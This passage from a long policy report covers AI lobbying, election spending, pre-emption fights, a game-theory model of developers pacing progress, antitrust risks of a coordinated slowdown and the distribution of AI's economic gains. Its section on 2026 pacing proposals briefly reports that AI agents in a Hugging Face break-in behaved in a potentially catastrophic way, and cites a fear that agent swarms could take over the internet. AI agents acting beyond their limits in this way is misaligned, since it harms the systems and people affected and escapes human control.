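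The interviews are limited evidence. The researchers gave each specialist a list of possible channels of influence, which may have suggested some of the answers. The counts show how many specialists thought a channel mattered, but not how much it changed any law. Most of the specialists did not think that US policy had already been captured. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a later and harsher study, describes the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

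Lobbying records show that industry has far more people lobbying on AI than its critics do. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them. In Brussels, 77 per cent of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. These figures do not show what the lobbyists asked for, but one of the congressional staffers said that trade associations generally opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues add that many firms support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

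Small firms lobby for lighter rules too. Two of the specialists mentioned Mistral, a French start-up. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former government official, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU AI Act.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that in recent decades technology firms have very rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and that the largest have more often exploited existing rules. The paper opposes a central AI regulator, so it was not written to defend regulation. However, Altman's request for licences shows that the industry's habits could change.

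### Money in the 2026 elections

AI firms and investors fought openly over regulation in the 2026 congressional elections, largely through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

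| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it wants | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Notable donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna | Amodei, $1 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million for |

Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic itself has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of it pays for elections. Brockman's donations are in some tension with Altman's warnings, but they are personal, so they do not prove what OpenAI wants as a company.

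The biggest fight was over Bores, a New York legislator who helped write the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in the Democratic primary. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on him, or 42 per cent of their $50.7 million in primary spending. (The figures in the table come from Stan and add up to slightly more.) Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated an author of the law but did not get an opponent of such laws nominated.

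Both networks became more cautious after that. In late October, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Such money can't change who wins, though it may buy goodwill with people certain to be in Congress. The group's largest expenditure on a competitive race, $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, failed, and most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

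These campaigns were about whether states should regulate large developers at all. Public First spent almost twice as much on Bores as its opponents did. A critic could say that Anthropic's allies were buying regulation, but the law Bores wrote would be a poor way to shut out start-ups, because its full duties apply only to firms with more than $500 million in revenue, including Anthropic.

### The attempt to override state laws

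Federal pre-emption, in which a national law replaces state ones, could undo most of these rules at once. Republicans in Congress revived the idea in November 2025 (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

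In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years while requiring audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Other House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Leading the Future was still campaigning for a single national rulebook in November.

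The draft resembles the bargain that Bristow and colleagues warned about, in which firms accept rules on the most dangerous systems to avoid rules on everything else. Four rich developers could easily afford two audits a year, and in return would escape state laws for three years. But pre-empting state laws would help start-ups too, perhaps more, since small firms find it harder to follow different rules in every state. It would therefore weaken regulation for almost everyone without giving the largest firms much protection from competitors.

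### Changes in market share

Regulation does not appear to have closed the market. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion and OpenAI's was about $6.7 billion, so Anthropic had about 17 per cent of their combined revenue. A year later, its share was 63 per cent. Prices also fell over the period, and Chinese open-weight models remained available.

Anthropic's warnings may have contributed to its rise by adding to its reputation for caution. Better products could explain the rise equally well, and the gain came at the expense of another large developer that also warned of catastrophe. State law is very unlikely to have caused it, because SB 53 had been in force for less than a year and imposed the same duties on both firms. The small number of frontier developers is also weak evidence that the warnings helped the largest firms, since there were already only three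 or four before any of these American laws took effect.

### Which kind of capture fits the record

So far, the evidence that rules have been weakened and delayed is much stronger than the evidence that they have been used to exclude rivals. California and New York exempted small developers from the full duties and cut penalties by 90 per cent, and California also dropped audits. Industry groups opposed even the weaker version of SB 53, and the most expensive campaign in AI politics aimed to override state laws altogether.

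Not all of this is capture, since Newsom and others had public-spirited reasons for wanting narrower or more flexible laws. A light rule might also be right for a technology that changes so quickly. The weakening of the laws is not evidence that warnings of catastrophe helped the largest firms. Without the warnings, California might never have passed a frontier AI law. The warnings were an obstacle to the firms and investors who worked hardest against such laws, and who mostly played down the danger.

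Amodei's proposal could change this assessment. A government that can block a model has the kind of control over entry that Stigler thought industries valued most. If the rules used a compute threshold without a revenue test, any newcomer that reached the frontier would be subject to that control. An incumbent with experienced testers and contacts in the agency might get approval in weeks while a new competitor waited for months. Whether that happened would depend on deadlines for decisions, a right of appeal and who pays for the tests, among other things.

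## Whether rivals can agree to slow down without forming a cartel

If developers cannot get a government to set a common rule, they could try to agree on one themselves. But antitrust law, which protects competition, normally forbids rivals from agreeing to improve their products more slowly. A cartel is a group of competitors that limits competition among its members, usually by fixing prices or holding back supply, and a pact to delay better models would hold back supply. The pact could also fail because its members are tempted to cheat, as many ordinary cartels have.

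### When restraint can last without a contract

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold marks the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed g, which is slower than full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because models already above the threshold stay dangerous until safety research catches up.

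A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit in proportion to

e^(αA − βB),

where α is larger than β. Its profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's, and both firms earn more if they advance together.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year at full speed raises a firm's own profit by about 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 10 per cent (α = 0.2 and β = 0.1), and that the threshold moves at half a racing firm's speed (g = 0.5). Two level firms on the threshold could race, or they could both pace, which means advancing at half speed and staying safe. A firm that paces for a year avoids danger but makes half a year's less progress, which costs it about 10 per cent of its profit, or (1 − g)α. If its rival paces too, the rival's slower progress gives back about 5 per cent, so the cost falls to about 5 per cent, or (1 − g)(α − β).

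Suppose also that the danger is the same however far the leader is above the threshold, and that firms discount future profits by 15 per cent a year. The formulas then give these values, in years of present profit:

| Danger per year above the threshold | If both race | If both pace | Which pattern can last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Racing |
| 7% | 8.3 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
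| 15% | 5 | 10 | Pacing |

At 3 per cent, pacing cannot last, because either firm could race and earn at least 12.5 whatever its rival did.

When the danger is 7 per cent, both firms prefer pacing, but the outcome depends on trust, as in an assurance game. They can keep pacing if each expects the other to continue. Racing can also last, because the danger depends only on whoever is ahead, so a firm that is level with a racing rival makes nobody safer by slowing down. A leader that slowed would give up 10 per cent of its profit to escape a 7 per cent danger.

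At 15 per cent, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so the two will not both always race.

However, the danger does not always restrain firms whose AI systems are already above the threshold. Two evenly matched firms in this position would have to stop and remain in danger until safety research caught up. By the model's formulas, they would wait up to about 1.7 years if the danger is 7 per cent and 4.6 years if it is 15 per cent. If safety research needs longer than that, they race.

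Faster safety research lets pacing firms move faster, so they give up less by holding back. If the threshold advanced at four fifths of full speed instead of half, firms could sustain pacing at any danger above 2 per cent, and racing would break down above 4 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh also find that, for some parameter values, firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing, so the agreement that suits them best is not always the safest.

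The model assumes that both firms can tell where the threshold is and agree on how dangerous it is to cross, but real developers disagree about both. A firm that estimated the danger at 3 per cent would want to race even if its rival estimated it at 15 per cent.

### Models that rivals cannot see

Developers can test each other's released models but not the ones still under development. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a capability and releasing it. A firm that breaks an understanding to slow down can race unseen during that delay, and by the time its rival responds, it has a lasting lead.

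In the example with a 7 per cent danger, pacing can last only if the delay is no more than about 4.7 years. The limit is about 2.1 years at 6 per cent and about one year at 5.5 per cent. At 10 per cent or more, pacing can last however long the delay is. These limits are long only because profits in the example grow slowly, whereas Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year. If profits, danger and discounting all moved ten times as fast, the 4.7-year limit would fall to less than six months.

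In this version of the model, a capability creates danger only after release. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face did not fit that assumption, because one of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Outsiders therefore have reason to look at unreleased models even if no firm is cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, work inside the company.

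The firms in the model sign no agreement. Each goes slowly as long as its rival seems to, and races if it finds that the rival has not. Economists use the same kind of strategy to explain how firms can keep prices high without a written deal, so the model shows that rivals can hold each other to a slower pace without a contract, but not that a court would allow it.

### What the developers proposed in 2026

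On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The following week, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*).

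The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Its signatories, who included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, asked Washington to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for a deliberate slowdown (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the statement was partly the company's work.

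State legislators went further on 3 September. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, who had sponsored the laws in New York, Illinois and California, called on all frontier developers to jointly negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify, and to set it up immediately. They said that technology was likely to move faster than governments could, and that the framework should not replace government action. But the five legislators were asking competitors to negotiate how fast to improve their products, and state legislators cannot protect those companies from federal antitrust law.

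Amodei published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on 12 September. It gives two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face agents had behaved in a way that might be catastrophic in a more capable system. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. An extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk.

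The plan has three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as some bank supervisors have at the banks they oversee. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of "unchecked" progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its rivals. The second step could resemble a cartel, and Amodei acknowledged that parts of it would need government support. The essay also says that developers could gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This makes the plan seem practical to someone worried about safety, but to an antitrust lawyer it may sound like competitors protecting their position.

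Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis responded favourably the same day. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

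### The lawsuit and the White House Accord

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division on 18 September. Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleges that the firms illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs want a court order against the alleged agreement and damages for every paying subscriber in the country. As of 3 October, no court had yet allowed the plaintiffs to represent the other subscribers (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

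On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a different kind of agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence in general, since Trump signed an order the same day replacing the second term with the first (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*). The Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The administration was considering making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

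In the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Those terms are nearly the opposite of pacing. The Accord carries much less antitrust risk than a slowdown because promises to hire auditors do not limit anyone's output, but Gan's objection that audits without a speed limit let the race continue applies to it.

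*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes that Congress pass a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside each developer, speed limits and pacing. The speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little human involvement. Pacing would let training continue but give developers time to make each model safe. Amodei now called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that it would expect to pause if others did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

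### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which means weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, even if the firms had a good reason for the agreement.

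Agreements to limit output usually fall in the per se category. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead, an antitrust researcher, argues that a coordinated pause could easily be placed there too, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. Suppose three developers promise to withhold any model that fails a test for helping to make biological weapons. Under the per se rule, they could not defend the agreement by showing that a withheld model was dangerous. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiffs would first have to show that the pause harmed competition. The developers could then defend it, and the plaintiffs could reply that a less restrictive measure, such as sharing test results without a joint promise to stop, would have worked as well.

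Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output outright, but this rule has exceptions. In that case, the Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football, because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement between its members. The Court still found the limits unlawful. Developers would find it harder to claim this exception, since each can sell a model without its rivals' help.

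Even under the rule of reason, developers might not be able to defend an agreement to slow down by arguing that they did it for safety. A society of engineers banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In the Court's view, Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not argue that competition itself was dangerous.

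A developer could point out that a client can pay more for a better engineer, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who weren't the developer's customers. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient for this reason, especially if an outside test triggered the pause. But a developer's lawyers have to consider the years of litigation it would take to find out whether a court would agree.

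### Why an effective pause is legally risky

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under it, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that a developer should pause if it finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

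The legal risk depends on how the developers commit themselves. This table follows Felstead's analysis:

| How the pause works | Antitrust risk | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each developer decides for itself | Low, since there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Medium | One firm's failed test still stops the others |
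| The developers sign a pausing agreement | High | A court may condemn it outright |
| A law requires the pause | Very low | A legislature has to pass it |

A promise to pause works better if it is firm, developers notify one another, someone checks compliance, and violators face penalties. But these features also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Fudenberg and Koh's advice to reveal hidden progress has the same problem if developers reveal it to each other, because cartel members would also share secret plans. An evaluator would reduce this problem by reporting only whether a developer has kept to the limit.

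The *Buist* complaint relies only on public statements, and alleges that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that the government might need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The plaintiffs treat this as proof that the firms knew of the legal danger, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof that they went ahead anyway. They do not claim that the fear of AI is fake, and the per se rule would not require them to.

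The public statements are better evidence that the executives wanted to coordinate than that they had agreed on anything specific. In the statements that Fortune and Stan quote, the executives set no speed limit and name no model that a firm would withhold. Several weeks of joint work could have produced common tests, which courts treat far more leniently than a joint limit on output. The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something. Customers could lose a lot from a real slowdown, because METR has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, customers who got each model six months late would always have one that could complete tasks only about a third as long.

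### What a safe harbour would add

A safe harbour is a rule that protects specified conduct from legal penalties. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) looks for one in existing law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects joint research. Courts must judge such research by the rule of reason, and plaintiffs who win can collect only their actual losses rather than the triple damages usual in antitrust cases.

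Suppose 50 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that an illegal slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5 per cent less for a year. Each subscriber lost $12, for a total of $600 million. Under the Sherman Act, the developers would owe three times that, or $1.8 billion. With the research law's protection, they would owe $600 million if they lost, and they might well win under the rule of reason.

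However, the research law excludes agreements that limit output. It could cover a joint search for better safety tests, but not a promise to stop when a model fails them. Felstead suggests Congress amend the law to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce a specific danger, through a process that is transparent, temporary and open to review. Another precedent is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts firms from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats. A similar exemption would let developers warn each other about a dangerous capability, but not agree to delay a product.

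A 2004 amendment to the research law also gives some protection to organisations that set voluntary standards, provided that their procedures are open and balanced and allow appeals. The firms that take part do not get the same protection. Three frontier developers meeting in private would probably not qualify as such an organisation, but a body that also admitted smaller developers, customers and independent researchers might.

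Government agencies can help without a new law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. New guidelines could explain which kinds of safety work competitors may do together. A developer can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released, perhaps because they feared that sharing unreleased models would attract regulators' attention. Clearer guidance might allow them to test unreleased models too.

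Subscribers and state attorneys general could sue AI developers that agreed to slow down, even if federal agencies promised not to. The waiver Amodei asked for would therefore need an act of Congress to be dependable.

### Objections to an exemption

The media scholar David Karpf agrees that commercial racing is dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. A leader has an interest in a rule that stops others from catching up. Doctorow similarly suspects that the developers want permission to stop competing.

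The plaintiffs in *Buist* also object on safety grounds. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could kill everyone if "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies controlled its safety. Developers that wrote their own limits might choose those that hurt their business least. The plaintiffs do not mind if the same companies ask Congress for regulation or an exemption, so they object to the private agreement rather than to slowing down.

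If Congress is willing to act, it could also impose the limit itself. An exemption lets firms agree and choose the terms, while a law requiring every developer to stop at the same point would make an agreement unnecessary. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution but the least likely to happen soon. The case for an exemption is that developers can recognise a new danger and change their limits faster than Congress can amend a law. That is a much stronger reason to let them respond together to an emergency for a few weeks or months than to let them set the industry's pace for years.

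### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

A safety agreement doesn't need to mention prices or divide up customers, so any such term would be a sign of collusion. But an agreement without such terms can still raise profits by letting every member spend less on research. Anthropic, for example, spends most of its compute budget on research and development. If an agreement let it save $2 billion of that while keeping the same customers and prices, its profit would rise by $2 billion. The real saving might be smaller, because Anthropic has to pay for much of its compute whether or not it uses it. Requiring developers to spend the savings on safety research would remove this extra profit and make the slowdown more useful.

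The conditions for slowing down should be public. If a developer delays a model because it failed a published test, outsiders can ask whether the test measures something dangerous. They can't tell whether rivals are worried about a model's dangers or about the cost of competing if the rivals only announce that they have all decided to wait. Anthropic has said that a credible pause would need rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

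Outside verification is necessary, but it does not by itself prevent a cartel. In 2003 the European Commission found that AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, had helped chemical manufacturers run a cartel, partly by comparing their sales with the market shares they had agreed on. An evaluator of AI models should therefore publish its findings and answer to someone other than the firms it checks. It should also keep each firm's launch dates, prices and customer lists from the other firms.

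Open entry depends on whether followers can catch up, as well as on whether new firms can sign. Suppose a leader is two years of full-speed work ahead of a follower. If an agreement makes both move at half speed, the follower stays two years behind for as long as the agreement lasts. If it limits only how far anyone may get ahead of safety research, the follower can move at full speed while the leader, already at the limit, moves at half speed. The follower then catches up after four years. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing works in this second way, and so does the version Amodei has defended, in which only the best models slow down. A leader gives up its advantage under such a rule, which is strong evidence against Karpf's suspicion if the final terms work this way. A ban on cheaper foreign models would weaken that evidence.

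An agreement should also expire unless a public body renews it. The state legislators want developers to cooperate until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. That aim is sensible, but without an end date or an outside judge, developers that profited from the slowdown could keep saying that the goal had not been met.

Government enforcement would remove most of the antitrust problem, since firms that obey a law are not conspiring. It could also bind a developer that refused to sign an agreement. But governments can also handle a slowdown badly. According to Nolan, the Trump administration restricted several frontier models in the summer of 2026, with few published rules. Anthropic had to suspend two models entirely for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. These delays raised no cartel concerns because they didn't require competitors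 to agree, but customers and developers had little way of knowing what would trigger the next one.

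## Who receives the gains from AI

The pace of AI development affects the size and timing of its gains, while prices and ownership largely determine who receives them. Users gain when they pay less for a service than it is worth to them. Workers gain if AI raises their pay, and the owners of AI firms gain if they can charge more than their costs. The owners of scarce inputs, such as chips and electricity, gain when developers bid against one another for them.

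### Dividing $100

Suppose a manufacturer would pay up to $130 to have an AI model translate its manuals, and the chips and electricity for the job cost $30, so the service creates $100 of value. If several developers offer equally good models, they undercut one another until the price is about $30, and the manufacturer gets nearly all of the $100. If only one developer offers such a model, it can charge almost $130 and keep nearly all of the $100 itself.

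Competing developers may also lose the gain to their suppliers. If chips are scarce, developers might bid the price of the inputs up to $80. The owners of the chips and power then get $50 more than they needed to supply them, and the manufacturer gets the other $50 of the gain.

| | Price | User's gain | Developer's gain | Input owners' gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several sellers, plentiful chips | $30 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
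| Several sellers, scarce chips | $80 | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| One seller, plentiful chips | $130 | $0 | $100 | $0 |

Workers have to bargain for their share. If the manufacturer's workers can claim half of its gains, they get $50 in the first case, $25 in the second and nothing in the third.

Market power doesn't reduce the $100 total in this example because there is only one customer. Suppose a second customer would pay $60, and the seller has to charge everyone the same price. After costs, the seller earns $100 if it charges $130 and sells only to the first customer, but $60 if it charges $60 and sells to both. It therefore charges $130, and the second sale, which would have created another $30 of value, doesn't happen.

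### What users have gained

AI prices have fallen quickly, as OpenAI's cuts in 2025 showed. Customers may save less on a whole job than on each token, because newer models sometimes use more tokens to reason. Anthropic's price cuts in 2026 slowed its growth but also saved its customers money.

Customers who pay about $10 for an hour of coding help, when DeepSeek's costs 50 cents, must find the better model worth at least $9.50 an hour more, unless their employers forbid Chinese models. It may be worth far more to them, but prices do not show how much. Prices also do not measure the gains to people who use free versions, which cost nothing both before and after the models improved.

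A business that saves money with AI may not pass the savings on to its customers. It has to lower its prices if its competitors do, but otherwise its owners can keep the money. Some of the gain to "users" is therefore profit for businesses that buy AI.

People in poorer countries have so far gained less because many fewer of them use AI. A $20 monthly subscription is a tenth of the income of someone who earns $200 a month. Free and open-weight models lower the price but don't fix unreliable electricity or slow connections. People in these countries also own few of the developers or chip makers, so most of their gains have to come from using AI. CNAS recommends that the United States keep most advanced compute at home and encourage other countries, apart from rivals such as China, to buy American AI. That could widen access, but it would leave most of the profits in the United States.

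### Pay and the labour share

American workers are receiving an unusually small share of the country's income. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income (the total that people and firms earn from production in the country), while corporate profits reached a record share. The 49.6 per cent figure comes from the Commerce Department. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

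Another official measure of the labour share was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter, its lowest level on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. This measure is higher partly because it includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve, quoted in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), said the share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001.

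That was two decades before ChatGPT, so today's AI cannot have started the decline. The usual explanations include earlier automation, weaker unions and competition from imports. AI may have added to the decline recently, but the share alone does not show by how much.

Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter rates, while US gross domestic income is more than $30 trillion. If every dollar of that revenue replaced a dollar of American pay, the labour share of income would fall by about a third of a percentage point. The true effect could be larger, because a firm might spend $1 on AI to save $5 in wages, and because other companies also sell AI. It could also be smaller, because much of the revenue comes from abroad or pays for work that nobody did before.

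The labour share can also fall even if no one's pay falls. If workers earn 50 out of a total of 100 and profits rise by 0.8, the workers' share drops to 49.6 per cent. The boom in chips and data centres could lower the share in this way even if AI had not yet replaced any workers. To measure AI's effect on pay, researchers would have to compare similar workers whose jobs are more and less exposed to it. CNAS reports that researchers are beginning to find effects of AI in national figures on productivity and employment, but that others dispute these findings.

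Workers' total pay can rise even as their share of national income falls, if the economy grows fast enough. Some leaders of frontier developers expect growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year, though economists tend to expect much less. If the workers' share fell from 50 to 35 per cent over five years, their total pay would still rise by about 13 per cent with annual growth of 10 per cent, but would fall by about 23 per cent with annual growth of 2 per cent. Most Americans seem to expect something closer to the second case. In a poll cited by CNAS, 70 per cent thought AI would reduce job opportunities and only 7 per cent thought it would increase them.

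### Owners of developers, chips and power

The largest developers still lose money on their operations by ordinary accounting, but their owners have become much richer. For example, Amazon and other investors held Anthropic notes, a form of loan that they could convert into shares. As Anthropic's value rose, the investors gained because those shares became worth more, but Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss. Mowshowitz attributes a loss of about $80 billion to this and points out that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

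Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). At the public offering price of $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), each holding is worth about $20 billion. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the company and Google owns 13.4 per cent (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). At Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion, these stakes are worth roughly $220 billion and $200 billion. All these values depend on what investors expect Anthropic to earn, and they could fall quickly.

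According to CNAS, chip makers have already collected large revenues from the AI boom, but it is less clear how firms that make models and applications will become profitable. This resembles the case in the table where chips are scarce. Most of the money Anthropic has committed to spend will also go to its suppliers.

Some suppliers have also bought shares in developers, which give them part of any future profits. Alongside its public share sale, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares to Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip maker TSMC. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to finance some of its payments for that equipment and now owns about $1 billion of its shares. Such a supplier can profit from high chip prices, and if those prices fall, it recovers some of the lost income through its shares because Anthropic becomes more profitable.

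Owners of power stations can gain in the same way as owners of chips, at the expense of households whose electricity bills go up. Amodei thinks AI companies should pay for any such increase, and Anthropic has promised to do so. This would protect households from higher bills without giving them a share of the gains.

### Income without control

Owning part of an AI developer does not necessarily give shareholders a say in what it does. Anthropic uses five classes of shares to separate ownership from control almost completely.

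| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and the co-founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
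| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | A few limited matters |

The general vote decides most shareholder questions and elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The co-founders hold one Class F share, which always has a majority of that vote, however many other shares Anthropic issues. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the number of co-founders still at Anthropic has been below three for 90 days.

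An investor who bought 1 per cent of Anthropic for about $15 billion would have a claim on 1 per cent of its profits but almost no influence. Each of Anthropic's co-founders has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, and Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98 per cent and keep the same say in the controlling vote.

The trust has power over appointments but little over decisions. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose their own successors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and doubts that it has much expertise in AI safety. The trustees are the head of a global health charity, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a Harvard physicist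 and Richard Fontaine, who runs CNAS.

This structure can protect Anthropic from shareholders who want it to cut safety work for quick profits, and it equally protects the founders from shareholders who want the company to be more careful. Suppliers have no votes on general matters, but their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner notes that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the firm.

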